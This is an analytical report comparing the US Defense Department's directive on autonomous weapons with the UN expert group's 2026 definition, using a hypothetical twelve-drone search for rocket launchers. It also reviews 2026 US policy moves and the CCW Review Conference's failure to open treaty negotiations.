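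Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, but the 2023 version limits this exemption to weapons that have no mode designed to make them autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must also not start selecting its own targets when its communication link fails. In the army vehicles with a "surrogate chain of command", the on-board copy of a superior therefore could not approve new targets during a radio failure.

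Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend a staffed base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. They may not select people as targets. The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against attacking equipment. Autonomous systems that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment are exempt too.

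This exemption makes military sense, but it covers the weapons whose supervisors have the least time to correct a mistake. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, defending a staffed base against missiles, appears to qualify. Exempt weapons still have to go through testing and legal review, where someone would need to raise the risk to friendly aircraft.

The testing rules also matter for drones whose owners can replace their software. The 2012 text requires testers, after any change to a weapon, to confirm that its critical safety features still work and to test each new operating state. An update that let a drone skip its request for approval should therefore trigger new tests, even if the aircraft looked the same.

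### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for the UN talks, describes this as a deliberate choice to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting. A person can exercise this judgement earlier, when deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

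"Appropriate" is vague on purpose. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the weapon's surroundings. This is a sensible reason to avoid one rule for every weapon, since a gun that has to stop a missile in five seconds cannot wait for approval. But the directive doesn't set a minimum for any situation, so the phrase would do little to stop an official from approving a poorly supervised weapon.

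The directive is more specific about displays, which must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show the system's status and include clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These requirements are useful, but a screen with only the word "launcher", a score and a button would easily meet the first.

Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the department has never said so directly. That interpretation seems too strong, because the directive lets senior officials approve such a weapon, and they could do so in secret.

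### The missing word "human"

The 2012 directive referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version uses only "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as "[a] person who operates a platform or weapon system". Sari notes that a human must therefore still make any assessment that the directive reserves to an operator.

Under this definition, a drone that takes its orders from a central computer could fall between the two categories if the drone were treated as the whole weapon system. If the computer orders drone 4 to attack a vehicle that no person has approved, drone 4 is not semi-autonomous, because the computer is not an operator and no operator selected the target. Taken alone, drone 4 is not autonomous either, because it cannot select targets.

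The gap closes if the weapon system includes the computer. The US military's standard definition of a weapon system supports including the computer, because it covers one or more weapons plus the equipment and personnel they need to function. On that reading, the computer and the drones form one autonomous weapon system, which senior officials have to review.

An army could still misapply the directive. The computer might come from a different supplier than the drones, plan fuel deliveries as well as attacks, and appear in the budget as command software. Officials might then review the drones as aircraft that only follow orders, and buy the software without considering it a weapon. This mistake would be less likely if the directive explicitly included any computer that selects targets in its definition of a weapon system.

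### New orders from the White House and Congress

In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt artificial intelligence faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In the presidential memorandum, he also ordered the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, or by around early September, according to Just Security. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or not released the result. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to American policy.

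The directive's definitions had already become a public issue. In February, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out partly over the use of Anthropic's Claude model in fully autonomous weapons. A promise not to supply a model for such weapons would mean little if the buyer and seller disagreed about which weapons were fully autonomous.

Congress may put some of the policy into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes. The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, but it also spells out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" should involve. Autonomous weapons would have to:

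- allow human operators to supervise them, with adequate monitoring data
- include a way to intervene or end an operation, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- comply with international law and the rules of engagement.

The draft would also create a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would turn the directive's review process into law and forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

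The records would be the most valuable addition. In the case of the farmer's lorry, they should show that the software's score fell before the missile left drone 4. The repository would include mistakes that somebody caught in time, so if outsiders were allowed to read it, it could supply some of the missing evidence about ordinary operations.

Requiring a means of intervention does not ensure that an operator can intervene in time. A ship's gun with a stop button would meet the requirement even if its operator needed six seconds to press the button and had only five. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

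A committee draft has no legal force. The Senate and the House of Representatives must agree on one bill, and their negotiators can drop or soften any of these provisions before the bill reaches the president.

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank now in use (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). One aim is to buy technology as fast as it changes. A memo two months later set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate committee's draft also calls for a command for robotics and autonomous systems, responsible for training and doctrine. Whoever writes the doctrine will strongly influence what "appropriate" human judgement means in practice.

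### The United Nations definition

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons and has 128 member states. Its group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. Sari quotes the report's definition of these weapons, in paragraph 25, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

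Which systems count depends on the word "capable". According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record before the group adopted the paragraph that the word refers to what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. A ship's gun designed to hit missiles could therefore count if it can also shoot down an airliner without human intervention.

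The chair also explained that a system still counts as autonomous if people give it a category of targets beforehand, such as "rocket launchers", and the system decides which objects belong to it. A "specific group of targets" is different because the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the group themselves. His example, a particular formation that they have identified, is very close to the American directive's formation of tanks. Both examples have the same weakness, because the formation may scatter before the weapon arrives.

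The report is less demanding on human control than many states had hoped. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, records In den Bosch's summary of it. The report requires control and human judgement to ensure these weapons comply with the international law that applies in war, and specifies how people exercise both. It also requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances.

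States already disagree about what this wording commits them to. Türkiye put on record that the wording sets no legal standard beyond existing law and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control during every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide its form. Under that approach, one government could require a person to approve every attack, while another could treat the decision to launch a swarm as sufficient human control.

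Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### One weapon or thirteen machines?

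Earlier drafts of the UN definition referred to "functionally integrated" components. Sari explains that this limited the definition to components the weapon needed to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without them, so the station would not have been part of the weapon. The new phrase, "operating together", could cover much looser arrangements. In den Bosch said it meant the same as the old one and merely avoided terms that delegations might understand differently, but Sari doubts this.

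Under either wording, the twelve drones and their computer are fairly clearly one autonomous weapon system if the computer can act without a person's approval. The computer finds the target in the drones' reports, selects it and sends drone 4 to attack, and none of the machines could do all of this alone.

The system's boundary is harder to identify. Suppose the computer also receives pictures from a reconnaissance satellite and from a second army unit's drones. On Monday the satellite detects the launcher, and on Tuesday one of the drones does. Sari points out that the combination of components that forms the weapon in such a network can change with the circumstances, and that people may not be able to determine it in advance. The definition, read literally, might cover any sensor that could contribute to an attack.

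Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. If a satellite is part of the weapon, they might have to review the satellite as well. That could be excessive for a satellite that mostly photographs crops. But under the older wording, a state could have argued that software was not part of a weapon because the weapon could fire without it.

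### The twelve drones under both definitions

The table applies the two definitions to several versions of the search for rocket launchers. The UN column follows the chair's explanation. No court or treaty body has tested any of these readings.

| Arrangement | US directive | UN definition |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers each drone and fires | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Computer proposes; the design always requires approval | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Probably not autonomous |
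| Computer proposes; a setting can remove the approval step | Semi-autonomous while approval is on, but needs senior review | Probably autonomous, even while approval is on |
| Computer chooses and nobody approves | Autonomous, if computer and drones count as one system; needs senior review | Autonomous |
| Drone decides and a supervisor can veto | Operator-supervised autonomous; needs senior review | Autonomous |
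| People identify three particular launchers, and the drones can attack only those | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Probably not autonomous |

The definitions disagree most clearly in the third row. The American categories depend largely on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, while the UN definition depends on what the weapon can do. The American approach fits military practice, because a commander who always requires approval runs a different kind of operation from one who does not. But a commander under pressure can change a setting in seconds. The UN approach accounts for that possibility but is hard to limit. Almost any armed drone with a camera could select its own targets if given new software, and the definition does not specify whether that capability counts before someone installs the software.

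Under both definitions, even nominal approval counts as a human choice of target. The approver who spent four seconds on the farmer's lorry intervened under the UN definition and selected a target under the American one. A government that wanted to rule out such approvals would have to rely on the separate requirements for "appropriate levels of human judgment" or for control and human judgement, neither of which specifies how much time or information an approver needs.

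In the United States, senior officials review the drones if they are classified as autonomous. Under the UN report, that classification has no legal effect for now, because the report only lists elements that a future agreement might contain.

### A mandate without a treaty

The CCW's member states met in Geneva in November 2026 for a Review Conference, which they hold about every five years. It ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST reported that the experts will instead draw up an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

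The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision that almost all the others want. According to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, and the United States and Israel also opposed introducing binding rules within a short time. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward.

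The United States favoured voluntary norms over an immediate treaty. This fits its directive, which relies on reviews within the Pentagon and lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons. Russia went further in September, saying it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that existing law applies in full and that autonomous weapons could help with compliance. More accurate weapons might kill fewer civilians, which is a reason to allow some of them but not to have no specific rules.

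In September, China supported the continued development of rules and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. But its 2018 paper for the same talks described lethal autonomous weapons as having five characteristics, including that nobody can stop them once they have started, that they kill regardless of conditions or targets, and that they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A ban based on that description would not cover the twelve drones if they had a working stop button. China can therefore support rules on autonomous weapons without giving up many weapons that other states would call autonomous.

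Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing, and that a patchwork of national interpretations could undermine international law. Counts of their supporters differ because they measure different things. More than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count of 98, which JURIST describes as including states that were merely open to negotiating.

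The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants a treaty. The ICRC (2026) worries that armed forces are loosening the limits on where and against what they use autonomous weapons, and that swarms and AI in targeting could add to the loss of human control. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. It wants limits on the rest, such as where and for how long they may operate. In a paper on the July draft of the experts' report, the ICRC (2026) called the proposed definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. After the conference, it said it regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control.

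The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people might not cover the twelve drones, because the drones look for vehicles. Limits on the search's area and duration would matter more for people near the vehicles, such as the farmer.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW, where no single state could block an agreement, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia has said that discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive, and the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both earlier treaties. A treaty without them could still set a standard that their allies and arms suppliers had to consider. But members might leave if they felt threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the treaty on mines.
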